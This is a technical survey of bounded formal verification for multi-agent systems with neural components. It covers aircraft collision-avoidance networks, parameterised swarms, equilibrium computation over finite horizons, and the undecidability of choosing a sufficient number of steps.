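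The table gives the time in seconds to check "the ownship can bring about a safe state at step k", with a limit of one hour. The split programs ran in parallel.

| k | −30 ft, single program | −30 ft, split | 10 ft, single program | 10 ft, split | 50 ft, single program | 50 ft, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.67 | 4.17 | 4.07 | 0.16 | 13.63 |
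| 3 | 303 | 104 | 994 | timeout | 0.67 | timeout |
| 4 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout | 3.20 | timeout |
| 5 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout | 9.63 | timeout |

The times from 90 feet are close to those from 50. In both cases, the aircraft are already moving apart, and Akintunde and colleagues think the single program is fast because tight bounds soon rule out a counterexample. They say splitting was more efficient from −30 and 10 feet because the search can stop at the first counterexample. The results from 10 feet are mixed, though. At three steps, the single program finished in 994 seconds and the split method ran out of time.

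Much of the split method's slowness seems to come from the number of programs. From 50 feet with k = 2, a single process took 42 seconds for the ownship's formula, which has 64 programs, and 5.7 seconds for the companion formula, which has 8. With k = 3, the companion formula took 214 seconds. If each program for the ownship's formula took as long as those did on average, all 16,384 would take over seven hours.

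Three to five seconds is a short horizon for a 25-second encounter. In the single-aircraft experiments, the same approach often reached ten steps, but those networks were smaller and the solver only had to find one bad run.

### Any number of agents

All this assumes we know how many agents there are, but a robot swarm might have anywhere from five to five thousand members. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) shows that verification is still possible for an unlimited number of agents, as long as the number of steps is limited.

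The agents are copies of one template, with the same network, rules and initial state. An agent can observe which actions the group performed in the last step, but not which agents performed them or how many did. The property being checked must be about a fixed number of agents *m*, such as "any two agents are alive after k steps". It must also be a claim about either every run or some run, not a mix of the two.

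The reduction keeps *m* ordinary agents and replaces all the others with one "zero-one" agent. For each state of the template, this agent records only whether at least one of the replaced agents is in that state. That is enough because the *m* agents can't count the others.

The time bound matters because the zero-one agent never runs out of members. Its members may act differently even when they are in the same state, so the group can split at every step. A real group of eight can't keep splitting for long, but a large enough real group can imitate every split over *b* steps. If each agent has two actions, 2ᵇ other agents are always enough.

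For properties of every run, checking the system with exactly *m* agents and the system with the zero-one agent is enough to decide the property for all group sizes. For properties of some run, we find the smallest real group that can imitate the zero-one system for *b* steps, and check every size from *m* up to the size of that group. Larger groups can do whatever smaller ones can, because an extra agent can copy an existing one. The checks can therefore also find an emergence threshold, a group size at and above which the property always holds.

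Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and regains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A network with two hidden layers of four units, trained in a group of four agents, determines from an agent's health whether that agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

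Two given agents can both be alive after 2 steps in a colony of any size. After 3, 4 or 5 steps, both can be alive in a colony of three or more agents, but not in a colony of two. If two agents take turns on guard, each loses 2 points and regains 1 per round, so after two steps both are down to 2 points and neither survives another turn. With three agents, each rests twice between turns and regains what it lost.

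For k = 5, the checks with two and three agents took 61 and 133 seconds, and together they settle the question for every colony size. A direct check of just six agents timed out after an hour, even for k = 4.

The property that the given agents survive in every run fails after one step, because all the volunteers might rest. Checking it on the zero-one system with two ordinary agents took 17 seconds for four steps and 21 seconds for five, but timed out for three. These networks have only eight hidden units, far fewer than those in VerticalCAS. Kouvaros and colleagues leave strategic properties to future work, so their method can't yet be used to check what some agents in a swarm can force against the rest.

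### When there are only finitely many states

If a system has finitely many states and every agent sees the whole state, we can decide what a coalition can force even in endless play, so no bound K is needed. Alur and colleagues show that for ATL, the time this takes grows linearly with the size of the game and the length of the formula.

ATL allows only one temporal operator after each coalition. A richer version, ATL∗, allows any combination, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete. In *Alternating-time Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) study games that end at a designated final state, such as checkmate. They find that ATL and ATL∗ each have the same complexity class as in endless play.

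Requiring runs to end at some point is weaker than requiring them to end within K steps. The formulas cover only runs that end, so a coalition that can keep the game going forever counts as able to force any property, even a contradiction. A step counter that ends the game after K steps prevents this. Partial observation also remains a problem when runs are finite but have no length limit. *Imperfect information in alternating-time temporal logic on finite traces* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) finds that the complexity results for infinite runs carry over to this case, although model checking becomes decidable for agents that remember everything if all actions are public.

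For finite systems under full observation, the choice between finite and infinite runs mainly affects how much computation checking takes. To check an ATL∗ formula, an algorithm converts the formula's temporal part into an automaton that reads the run. For finite runs, an ordinary automaton is enough, which accepts or rejects when the run ends. Infinite runs need an automaton whose acceptance depends on which states it visits infinitely often, and such automata are often much larger.

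In *ATL∗AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli (2026) used one tool to compare the speed of checking finite and infinite runs. In their test system, a coalition tries to raise a counter to its maximum. Checking finite runs was often several orders of magnitude faster, especially for long formulas.

How the tool stores the system also affects its speed. Listing every state took more than 27 hours for a model with nearly 500,000 states. A symbolic version, which represents sets of states as compact diagrams, handled over 3 million states in less than an hour and a half. Long formulas remained a bottleneck even for finite runs, and every automaton translator ran out of resources on formulas with 19 or more nested goals.

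Checking endless play is still feasible for small systems. In a test where processes share a resource and none should wait forever, the tool checked six processes (257 states) in 21 seconds, while an older tool for a more general logic needed 60,851 seconds, or about 17 hours.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers, in which two automated defenders share a budget and each action uses part of it. They looked for the smallest budget that guarantees no server remains compromised after 10 steps, although the formula they print appears to cover only one server. That minimum depends on the rule that turns a defender's observations into a level of suspicion, which determines the actions it may take. It was 10 units under the best of four rules and 14 under the two worst.

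These suspicion levels stand in for partial observation, because a real defender sees only the servers it monitors. The tool itself assumes full observation, so the defenders can still choose among their permitted actions using facts they could not know, like the pilots above. The guarantees may therefore be too optimistic. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli justify the workaround on the grounds that ATL∗ is undecidable under partial observation, but that result concerns runs without a length limit. With finitely many states and 10 steps, only finitely many strategies depend solely on what each defender has seen, so the problem under partial observation is decidable, though solving it could possibly take far too much computation.

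## How to compute equilibria over K stages

Both pilots want to avoid a collision, although each may also care about fuel or dislike abrupt manoeuvres. Asking what one pilot can force ignores this shared goal, because it treats the other pilot as an opponent. For agents with separate goals, we can look for an equilibrium instead. With one known starting state and K stages, an equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm can find one. Finding a good one is much harder, and most of Yan and colleagues' work deals with that problem.

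### The model

A neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game consists of several agents and an environment. The environment's state is a list of real numbers, so it may have infinitely many possible values. Each agent has

- a finite set of local states;
- a neural network that takes the states of all the agents and the environment and outputs one of finitely many percepts;
- a finite set of actions, with a rule that lists the available ones for each local state and percept;
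- a rule that gives the probabilities of its next local state.

At each stage, every agent's network produces a new percept. The agents then choose their actions simultaneously, and each agent's next local state is drawn at random. The environment's next state is a fixed function of its current state and the agents' actions. Agents receive rewards for the states they visit and the actions they take, and each aims to maximise its expected total reward over the K stages, without discounting.

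In the two-aircraft game, the percept is the advisory, the local state is the pilot's trust in the system, from 1 to 4, and everything else belongs to the environment. After each advisory, the pilot can choose either of two non-zero accelerations that suit it, or not accelerate. A non-zero acceleration counts as compliance and raises trust by one level with probability 1 − ε, up to a maximum of 4. Zero acceleration lowers trust by one level with the same probability, down to a minimum of 1. The non-zero accelerations for "clear of conflict" are 3 feet per second squared up or down, so a pilot who hears that advisory and holds the current climb rate oddly counts as ignoring it.

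Agents see the full state of the game, so each pilot can even react to the other's trust level.

### A finite tree in a continuous environment

Although altitude varies continuously, only finitely many altitudes can occur within K stages of a given start. Each of the two pilots chooses one of three accelerations, which makes nine combinations, and each pilot's trust then either changes or stays the same. A state therefore has at most 9 × 4 = 36 possible successors, and after four seconds there are at most 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, final states. We can draw this as a tree with the start at the root and one node for each history.

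Every node contains specific numbers, so an algorithm can find its advisories by running the networks on them. In the mixed-integer programs of the previous sections, the networks' inputs were unknowns, so the programs needed constraints for every ReLU unit. The tree doesn't need these constraints, so the networks don't have to be piecewise linear and can use sigmoid units, for example. If the algorithm runs the networks in the same rounded arithmetic as the aircraft, the tree contains the advisories that the aircraft would actually issue.

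However, the result covers only one starting state. An equilibrium for an intruder 50 feet above the ownship may not be one at 51 feet, because a different advisory might have the highest score somewhere in the tree. Akintunde and colleagues could cover a range of starting altitudes with one program. The tree also allows only finitely many chance outcomes at each stage, so it can include a gust of wind with three possible strengths, but not one whose strength can be any number in an interval.

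### Backward induction

Backward induction finds an equilibrium by starting with the last decisions. At a node where one stage remains, the rewards for each combination of actions are known, so the agents face a one-shot game. John Nash proved that every such game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium if agents may randomise. We compute an equilibrium, record its expected payoffs at the node, and repeat this for every other node at that stage. These payoffs define one-shot games at the stage before. When we reach the root, we have an action, or probabilities over actions, for every node.

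The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose an agent changes its choices at several nodes. Undoing the latest changes doesn't lower the agent's payoff, because each original choice was a best reply given everything that follows. The same is then true of the changes at the stage before, and so on back to the original strategy, so the changes cannot have raised the agent's payoff.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* adds that the agents' choices in this equilibrium need only depend on the current state and the number of stages left, so they don't have to remember how they reached that state.

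We can also check a proposed equilibrium by looking for a profitable change at a single node, since every profitable deviation includes one. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025) studies this problem for games with finitely many states, where each strategy is an automaton and the input gives K in binary. To refute a subgame-perfect equilibrium, an algorithm can guess a history after which one such change helps an agent, then compare the agent's chances of success with and without it. This takes only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

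Checking an ordinary Nash equilibrium is harder than checking a subgame-perfect one. It is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. A deviation counts here only if it raises an agent's payoff from the start of the game. Such a deviation may need many changes that are worthless individually, since a change at a history that the agents never reach under the proposed strategies gains nothing by itself. The algorithm therefore has to work out an agent's best reply stage by stage, and Rajasekaran and Vardi point out that this is about as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium from scratch. The two checks differ in difficulty because the game is described compactly. If we have already built the whole tree, one pass from the last stage to the root is enough for either check.

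### Asking for given payoffs

An equilibrium always exists, so it is more useful to ask whether one has given payoffs, such as a probability of at least 0.99 that the aircraft end up safely apart. No algorithm can answer this kind of question for every infinite-horizon game, but it is decidable for games with K stages.

To see why, take the probability of each action at each node as an unknown, along with each agent's expected payoff from that node onwards. Suppose agent 1 plays action *a* with probability p(a), agent 2 plays *b* with probability q(b), and Z₁(a, b) is agent 1's expected total if they play *a* and *b* now and follow their strategies afterwards. Agent 1's expected payoff V₁ at this node must satisfy

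V₁ = Σ p(a) · q(b) · Z₁(a, b),  and  V₁ ≥ Σ q(b) · Z₁(a, b) for every action *a*.

The equation sums over all pairs of actions to define agent 1's payoff. The inequalities sum over *b* and ensure that no single action would give agent 1 a higher payoff. Agent 2 has matching conditions, and the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. Z₁(a, b) is the immediate reward plus the average of V₁ over the possible next nodes.

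These conditions, and requirements such as "V₁ is at least 5 at the root", use only addition, multiplication and comparison. Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers can therefore decide whether they can all be satisfied at once. Yan and colleagues derive the conditions but do not draw this conclusion. The same argument works for Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect, because each agent in a finite tree has only finitely many deterministic strategies to deviate to.

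Tarski's algorithm also works when equilibrium probabilities are irrational. A one-off game between two agents with rational payoffs always has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities, but Nash found a game with more agents in which every equilibrium needs irrational ones. A program can still store such a number exactly, for example by representing 1/√2 as the positive solution of 2p² = 1.

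Rajasekaran and Vardi instead give every probability a fixed number of binary digits, on the grounds that real programs have finite precision. This excludes even simple fractions such as 1/3, which has no finite binary expansion. In the game with the runner and the snowball, 1/3 is the runner's equilibrium probability for K = 2.

Decidability doesn't guarantee that the computation is practical, since the number of unknowns grows exponentially with K. Even when equilibria exist, it's possible that none of them meets a given threshold.

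### Why the best choice at each stage can be bad overall

A one-off game can have several equilibria, so backward induction needs a rule for choosing among them. A natural rule is to choose the equilibrium with the highest total reward (social welfare). Yan and colleagues give a two-stage game in which this rule fails badly. Agent 1 chooses between up and down, and agent 2 between left and right. These are the payoffs after the first choice, with agent 1's payoff listed first. I set one free parameter to −1,000.

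| First stage | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: up** | 1, −999 | 3, −1000 |
| **Agent 1: down** | play the second stage | 0, 0 |

If they play down and left, they choose again:

| Second stage | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: up** | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: down** | 0, 0 | 5, 2 |

In the second stage, "up and left" is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 8, and "down and right" is one with a total of 7. Backward induction with the highest-total rule selects "up and left", which gives agent 1 nothing. So in the first stage, agent 1 does better by playing up, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2's best reply is left, and the agents receive 1 and −999, a total of −998.

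Now suppose the agents would play "down and right" in the second stage. Agent 1 can then expect 5 from playing down in the first stage, agent 2 still prefers left, and the total is 7. This is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. By lowering the −1,000 and −999 further, we can make the gap between the two totals as large as we like.

By gaining the extra point in the second stage, the agents lose over a thousand in the first, because the split of the later reward determines whether agent 1 is willing to get there. So the best equilibrium for the whole game may have to give less than the best total in some of its subgames.

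The choice can also be unstable. If someone estimates the 8 as 6.9, the rule switches to the other equilibrium and the total jumps from −998 to 7. This matters when agents learn the payoffs from experience. The convergence proof in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* assumes that small errors in the estimated payoffs cause only small errors in the payoffs of the selected equilibrium, which rules out jumps like this. The method is also slow because it computes an equilibrium at every learning update. It finished only on a small repeated game, and the runs in all the other test environments hit a 96-hour limit.

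### Optimising the whole tree at once

To find the equilibrium with the highest total from the start, we maximise V₁ + V₂ at the root, subject to the conditions from the decidability argument at every node. Yan and colleagues prove that the solutions of these conditions are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria, so an optimal solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total. In the example, the solver could trade the 8 for the 7 because it chooses the strategies for both stages together.

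This is a nonlinear program, since the conditions multiply one agent's probabilities by the other's and by the payoffs of later nodes. Such programs are generally much harder to solve than linear ones, and this one can be huge. For two agents, the number of nodes at which they have to make a decision is in the worst case

v = (Bᴷ − 1)/(B − 1),  where B = |A₁| · |A₂| · |S₁| · |S₂|.

Here agent i has |Aᵢ| actions and |Sᵢ| states. With two actions and two local states per agent, and a single percept, B is 16. Four stages then give 65,535/15 = 4,369 nodes, and eight stages give 286,331,153. The program has up to |A₁| + |A₂| + 2 variables and 2|A₁||A₂| + 2|A₁| + 2|A₂| + 4 constraints per node, or 6 variables and 20 constraints in this example. The totals are up to 26,214 variables and 87,380 constraints at K = 4, and 1.7 billion variables and 5.7 billion constraints at K = 8.

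The formula often overestimates the number of successors because it allows percepts to vary freely, even though the networks determine them. In the aircraft game, each pilot has 4 trust levels and 9 advisories, which gives 36 states per pilot. With three actions per pilot, the formula gives B = 11,664, but a node has at most 36 successors. The number of nodes still grows exponentially in K.

### Frozen subgame improvement

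Because the full program soon becomes too large, Yan and colleagues developed an approximate method called frozen subgame improvement. It works as follows.

1. Find any subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction.
2. Pick one path from the root to a last decision, for instance at random.
3. Freeze the strategies and payoffs at every node that is not on the path.
4. Solve the nonlinear program for the nodes on the path only.
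5. Replace the old strategies on the path with the new ones, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium after every round. If a node is not on the path, neither are the nodes that follow it, so its part of the game hasn't changed and its strategies still form an equilibrium. The solver enforces the equilibrium conditions at the nodes on the path. The total never falls, because the solver can always keep the old strategies.

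In the two-stage example, one round is enough if the path goes through the second-stage game. The solver then adjusts both stages together and finds the total of 7.

The method is not guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium. It changes one branch at a time, so it can get stuck when an improvement requires changing two branches together. For example, two agents may be willing to take a certain first step only if a deviation by either of them would lead to a bad outcome. If those deviations lead to separate branches, changing only one branch gains nothing.

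A variant saves more work by restricting agents' memory to the current state and stage. All histories that reach the same state at the same stage then share one node, and each round optimises all the nodes that can lead to a chosen last state. The resulting strategies remain an equilibrium even if agents can remember more. But the best total may be lower than with full histories, because limiting memory can rule out better equilibria here too.

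### Correlated equilibria

Drivers at an intersection usually avoid having to choose among equilibria by following a traffic light. A correlated equilibrium relies on a similar device, which draws a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and recommends to each agent its own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no agent can expect to gain by disobeying, given what its recommendation reveals about the others'.

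In the two-car game from the first section, suppose a light signals car 1 to proceed and car 2 to yield with probability 1/2, and otherwise the reverse. A car with a green light gets 5 by proceeding and −10 by yielding. A car with a red light gets −5 by yielding and −100 or −1,000 by proceeding. So both obey, and each has an expected payoff of 0. Without a signal, the equilibria either favour one car or have both randomise independently and do worse.

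Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because the signalling device can draw each agent's action independently. The best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium is therefore at least as high as in a Nash equilibrium. However, correlated equilibria require someone to build a signalling device that the agents share.

Correlated equilibria of a one-off game are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a linear program that finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total, using one variable for each combination of actions. For two pilots with three accelerations each, the program has 9 variables and 22 constraints, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-agent game is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. The available methods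 find the Nash equilibrium with the highest total by computing all of them, and there can be exponentially many. With three or more agents, finding a Nash equilibrium remains a nonlinear problem even once we know which actions each agent uses.

Much of this advantage disappears over several stages. Backward induction still needs only a linear program at each node. But if we optimise over the whole tree, the program multiplies the probabilities of recommendations by the unknown payoffs of later nodes, so it is nonlinear again. This program can also be larger than the one for Nash equilibria if the agents have many actions.

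### Two cars and two parking spaces

Yan and colleagues first tested their methods on two cars that have to park on a five-by-four grid with some forbidden cells and one-way rules. Car 1 covers two cells per move and car 2 covers one. Each car loses 1 point for every state in which it is not parked, and both lose 20 if they occupy the same cell. In a second version, car 2 also earns 5.5 points if it reaches a certain cell with its first move. The model contains no trained network because the cars' perception is exact. It has 258 states for K = 6 and 386 for K = 8.

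The table shows the total reward of the equilibrium that each method found.

| Equilibrium | K | Bonus | Backward induction | Frozen subgame improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8 | no | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Nash | 8 | yes | −5.0 | −4.5 |
| Correlated | 8 | yes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Correlated | 6 | yes | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Two of these totals are inferred. Backward induction for Nash equilibria returned the same routes with and without the bonus. Frozen subgame improvement appears to return the same routes for K = 6 as for K = 8.

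In the backward induction solution, both cars park when K is 8 moves. When K is 6, car 1 takes the nearest space and car 2 collects the bonus, which leaves car 2 too little time to reach the other space. Frozen subgame improvement finds a better solution for K = 6, in which both cars park.

The shorter horizon also reduces the penalty for leaving a car on the road. Six moves pass through seven states, so a car that never parks loses 7 points. If car 1 parks after one move, it loses 1 point, and these losses and the bonus add up to the reported total of −2.5. With K = 8, the same behaviour would lose two more points. The model doesn't count anything after the horizon, although a real car would still need a space after the sixth move.

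All computations took a few seconds at most. For K = 8, a round of improvement for Nash equilibria took 3.8 seconds when it covered 37% of the states and 1.1 seconds when it covered 26%. Backward induction took 4.9 seconds for correlated equilibria and 1.4 seconds for Nash equilibria, probably because car 1 moves twice per stage and so has up to 12 actions, which means the linear program at a node can have 48 variables.

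### Two aircraft

The two-aircraft game uses the trained VerticalCAS networks. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues give both pilots the altitude gap at a given second as their reward, and compare this with a zero-sum version in which the intruder's pilot tries to minimize the gap. In equilibrium, the aircraft reach a gap of 100 feet sooner when the pilots share a reward, as expected, because their best equilibrium is then the best joint plan. The assumed goals can therefore change the verdict. An analyst who treats the intruder as hostile would conclude that the aircraft cannot get far enough apart in time, even though two cooperating pilots could.

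Another experiment adds trust and fuel to the rewards and sets a safety limit of 200 feet. The intruder starts 50 feet above the ownship, and the aircraft are moving apart at 10 feet per second. The ε columns give the probability that a pilot's trust stays the same when it would otherwise change.

| Seconds | ε, ownship | ε, intruder | States | Building the model (s) | Nash (s) | Correlated (s) | Final gap (feet) |
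|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 82 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 836 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 123 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6,997 | 36.6 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 199 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 251 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 82 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3,174 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 123 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 36,639 | 1,497 | 26.7 | 5.8 | 199 |

Here, correlated equilibria were faster to compute than Nash equilibria, and both gave the same gaps. Building the model was by far the slowest part, taking 25 minutes in the largest case. The number of states is about 5 times that of the four-second case without uncertainty, but the building time is about 41 times as long. The prototype is therefore probably inefficient, since the time spent running the networks should grow roughly in proportion to the number of states.

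The pilots follow every advisory over two and three seconds, but ignore 20 to 25% of them over four seconds. In one run, the ownship's pilot hears an order to strengthen the descent when the gap is 107 feet, but does not accelerate. The gap ends at 199 feet, just below the safety limit.

Yan and colleagues mention that this deviation reduces fuel consumption, but I think the pilots deviate because of the rewards printed in the paper. Up to a gap of 200 feet, a pilot's reward increases with the gap and with trust, and fuel use is not penalized. Above 200 feet, the reward for gap and trust drops to zero and accelerating is penalized, so the pilots lose reward by crossing the safety limit. If the ownship's pilot had obeyed the order with the gentler of the two accelerations and everything else had stayed the same, the final gap would have been about 214 feet, and both pilots would have lost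 their reward for the final state. The equilibrium is correct for these rewards, but they give the pilots an incentive to keep the gap just below the safety limit.

These horizons are short compared with a countdown of up to 40 seconds. From three to four seconds, the number of states grew by a factor of 8 without uncertainty and by a factor of 12 with it. If it kept growing by a factor of 8 each second, there would be about 1.8 billion states at ten seconds.

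### Uncertain probabilities and limited views

The values of ε in the aircraft game are assumptions, and nobody measured how pilots' trust changes. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval. They look for strategies that form an equilibrium for every choice within the intervals. Their games have finitely many states and no networks.

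With this stronger requirement, an equilibrium may not exist even for a finite horizon. For example, suppose a single agent chooses once between a safe option, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one, which gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Only the safe option is optimal if the probability is 0.4, and only the risky one is optimal if it is 0.6, so no choice, even a randomised one, is optimal in both cases.

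For two agents with directly opposed interests, the problem is milder, since each only needs the strategy with the best worst-case guarantee. He and Parker solve such games by adding a player called nature, who picks the probabilities and effectively sides with the opponent. In their tests, this took about as long as solving the game with known probabilities. When the agents' goals are not directly opposed, nature instead tries to minimise the total reward, and the result is a more complicated three-player game.

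The other strong assumption is that each pilot sees the full state. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) drops it for one of two agents, which sees only its network's output while the other sees everything. The paper applies this model to a car that encounters a pedestrian and to a pursuit game. A follow-up, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), uses the same one-sided setting with ReLU networks. But the model assumes that the two agents' interests are directly opposed and that play has no last stage, so it doesn't cover two pilots who both want to avoid a collision and each see only part of the situation.

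With K stages, an equilibrium still exists in that case, and the question about given payoffs is still decidable, because each pilot has only finitely many deterministic strategies. But backward induction no longer works. A pilot who can't tell two nodes apart has to make the same choice at both, and the best choice depends on how likely each node is. Those probabilities depend on both pilots' earlier choices, which backward induction has not yet determined when it reaches those nodes.

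## How to choose the number of steps

The methods so far take K as given. An engineer would like to pick a K large enough that if the system has no violation in its first K steps, it never has one. Every system has such a K, but no algorithm can compute it in general.

### No algorithm returns a sufficient K

Violations are semi-decidable, since raising K one step at a time eventually finds any that exist. If the system is safe, though, we need another way to know when to stop.

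A number of steps K is sufficient for a system if the absence of violations up to step K implies that there are none at all. Every system has a sufficient K, because any number works if the system is safe, and the length of the shortest run to a violation works if it is unsafe. But no algorithm can compute a sufficient K for every loop that contains a ReLU network. If one could, we could decide unbounded safety for these loops by computing K and then checking that many steps, both of which take finite time, but unbounded safety is undecidable.

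No algorithm can compute a sufficient number of steps K for every system, or even an overestimate, because any number larger than a sufficient K is also sufficient. So no formula can derive a safe bound from features such as the number of agents and the size of their networks. Even small systems can take a very long time to fail. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that halt when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. A loop that simulates this machine, with "halted" as the bad state, passes every check that covers fewer steps.

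Testing a learned program on longer and longer inputs has a similar limit. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) study agents on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, an agent reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. Its controller has finitely many internal states. They prove that no algorithm can take any two such agents and return a length L such that, if the agents read, write and move identically on every input of up to L symbols, they do so on all inputs. L bounds the length of the input, not the number of steps.

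The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose two agents both simulate the same Turing machine for as many steps as the input has symbols, then stop. If the machine has halted by then, one agent writes a 0 and the other writes a 1. The agents therefore differ on some input if and only if the machine halts. Given L, we could find out whether the machine ever halts by running both agents on the finitely many inputs of length up to L.

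Papazov and colleagues trained small controllers on recordings of an expert program adding numbers of at most three digits. Several of these controllers made no mistakes in tests with 5,000-digit numbers, where a single addition can take 50 million steps. But the researchers also constructed a controller with 14 states, only three more than the expert, that matches the expert on every binary addition within the training lengths and stops too early on longer ones. Training avoided such controllers in most runs, even when the network was large enough to represent them, and nobody yet knows why.

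The result doesn't rule out a proof about one particular pair of agents. Papazov and colleagues extracted explicit finite-state controllers from trained networks and showed by induction that these controllers match the expert on inputs of every length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs.

### Finite systems have a threshold

For a system with finitely many states, such as a digital circuit, an algorithm can compute a sufficient K. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) surveys a method that searches for a violation in runs of at most k steps and then raises k. The search stops when it finds a violation, when the problem becomes too hard, or when k reaches a sufficient number of steps, called the completeness threshold.

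For a safety property, we can use the smallest number of steps within which each reachable state can be reached. If a bad state is reachable, some run reaches it within that many steps. This number is hard to compute because we have to show that every state at the end of a longer run is also at the end of a shorter one. It is easier to ask a solver for the longest run that never repeats a state. The length of that run is also sufficient, but it may be much larger than necessary. If a system has 1,000 states and each can follow any other, one step is enough to reach any state, while a run without repetition can take 999 steps.

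Even the smaller number of steps can be too large to check. A circuit that counts in binary needs only about as many components as it has bits, but a 32-bit counter that starts at zero takes about 4.3 billion steps to reach its last state. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) points out that the threshold can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The solver's formula contains a copy of the system for every step, and solving it can take time exponential in its length, so the whole procedure is doubly exponential. Older methods need only singly exponential time because they record which states they have visited, whereas a solver may encounter the same state on many different paths.

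Looking for the smallest sufficient K does not avoid the problem either. As Clarke and colleagues note, this K is 0 if the property holds and otherwise the length of the shortest violation, so finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds.

Some circuits are easier, and about a quarter of the hardware components in one study had a threshold of this kind below 20. Counters are the main cause of long runs without repetition. When Biere and colleagues wrote, solvers usually could not get beyond about 80 steps in reasonable time, though a check of an Alpha microprocessor reached 144.

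Loops with real-valued variables may keep reaching new states forever, and then no finite number of steps covers them all. Rounding makes the number of states finite, but the threshold may still be as impractical as the 32-bit counter's.

### Grounds for a choice

The best reason to choose a particular K is that the task ends after K steps. Biere and colleagues describe a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and produces one bit of the result per step. Five steps are enough to check the fifth bit, because later steps don't affect it.

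A VerticalCAS encounter also has a natural end, when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the single-aircraft experiments of Akintunde and colleagues, this happens 25 seconds after the encounter begins. Each step takes one second, so the approach takes 25 steps, but the published checks stop at 10, when the aircraft are still too far apart horizontally to collide. The checks therefore show whether the aircraft can be within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude at a given second during the first 10 seconds, but not whether the networks prevent a collision 15 seconds later.

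Even 25 steps would be slightly too few. Suppose the countdown ends when the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet and the aircraft then pass directly over or under each other. Their relative position has to change by another 1,000 feet before they are 500 feet apart again. At a closing speed of 500 feet per second, this takes two seconds, so K should be 27. If one aircraft overtakes the other at a relative speed of 50 feet per second, this takes 20 seconds, so K should be 45. The model contains no horizontal speeds, so the engineer has to supply them.

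Each published check covers a single step, so ruling out a collision would also require checking every step at which the aircraft are horizontally close.

If a task has no natural end, we can choose the number of steps by estimating how soon a fault would appear. Akintunde and colleagues say their method looks for "shallow bugs", which appear within a few steps. They add that experience with bounded model checking shows that many bugs are shallow. For example, Biere and colleagues report searches of 13 IBM hardware designs with known bugs, using bounds of 5 to 38 steps. This is good evidence that short searches are worthwhile, but weaker evidence that deep bugs are rare, because the sample contains only bugs that somebody had found, and shallow ones are easier to find. Learned controllers may also fail differently from circuits.

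I would rather base the number of steps on the physics of the system where possible. An aircraft that descends at 22.5 feet per second and pulls up at a quarter of gravity takes 2.8 seconds to level off, so two steps are too few to show whether it levels off in time. In the earlier counterexample, which started at that speed, the violation came at step 3.

Often, though, the solver's running time determines K. Some of the ten-step VerticalCAS checks reached the one-hour limit, which may be why the checks stop at ten steps. If the running time triples with each step, as it did for the split method on FrozenLake, ten times the computing power allows only about two more steps. A K chosen this way depends on the computing budget, and there is no reason to expect faults to appear within that many steps.

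### Failure after the horizon

Suppose a quantity x starts at 0, grows by 0.1 per step, and must stay below 5. The system passes every check up to step 49 and fails at step 50, when x reaches 5. An error that slowly accumulates in a navigation system could behave like this.

A similar system multiplies x by 0.98 before adding 0.1. Its value after K steps is 5 · (1 − 0.98ᴷ), which approaches 5 but never reaches it.

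| Step | x with constant drift | x with damped drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
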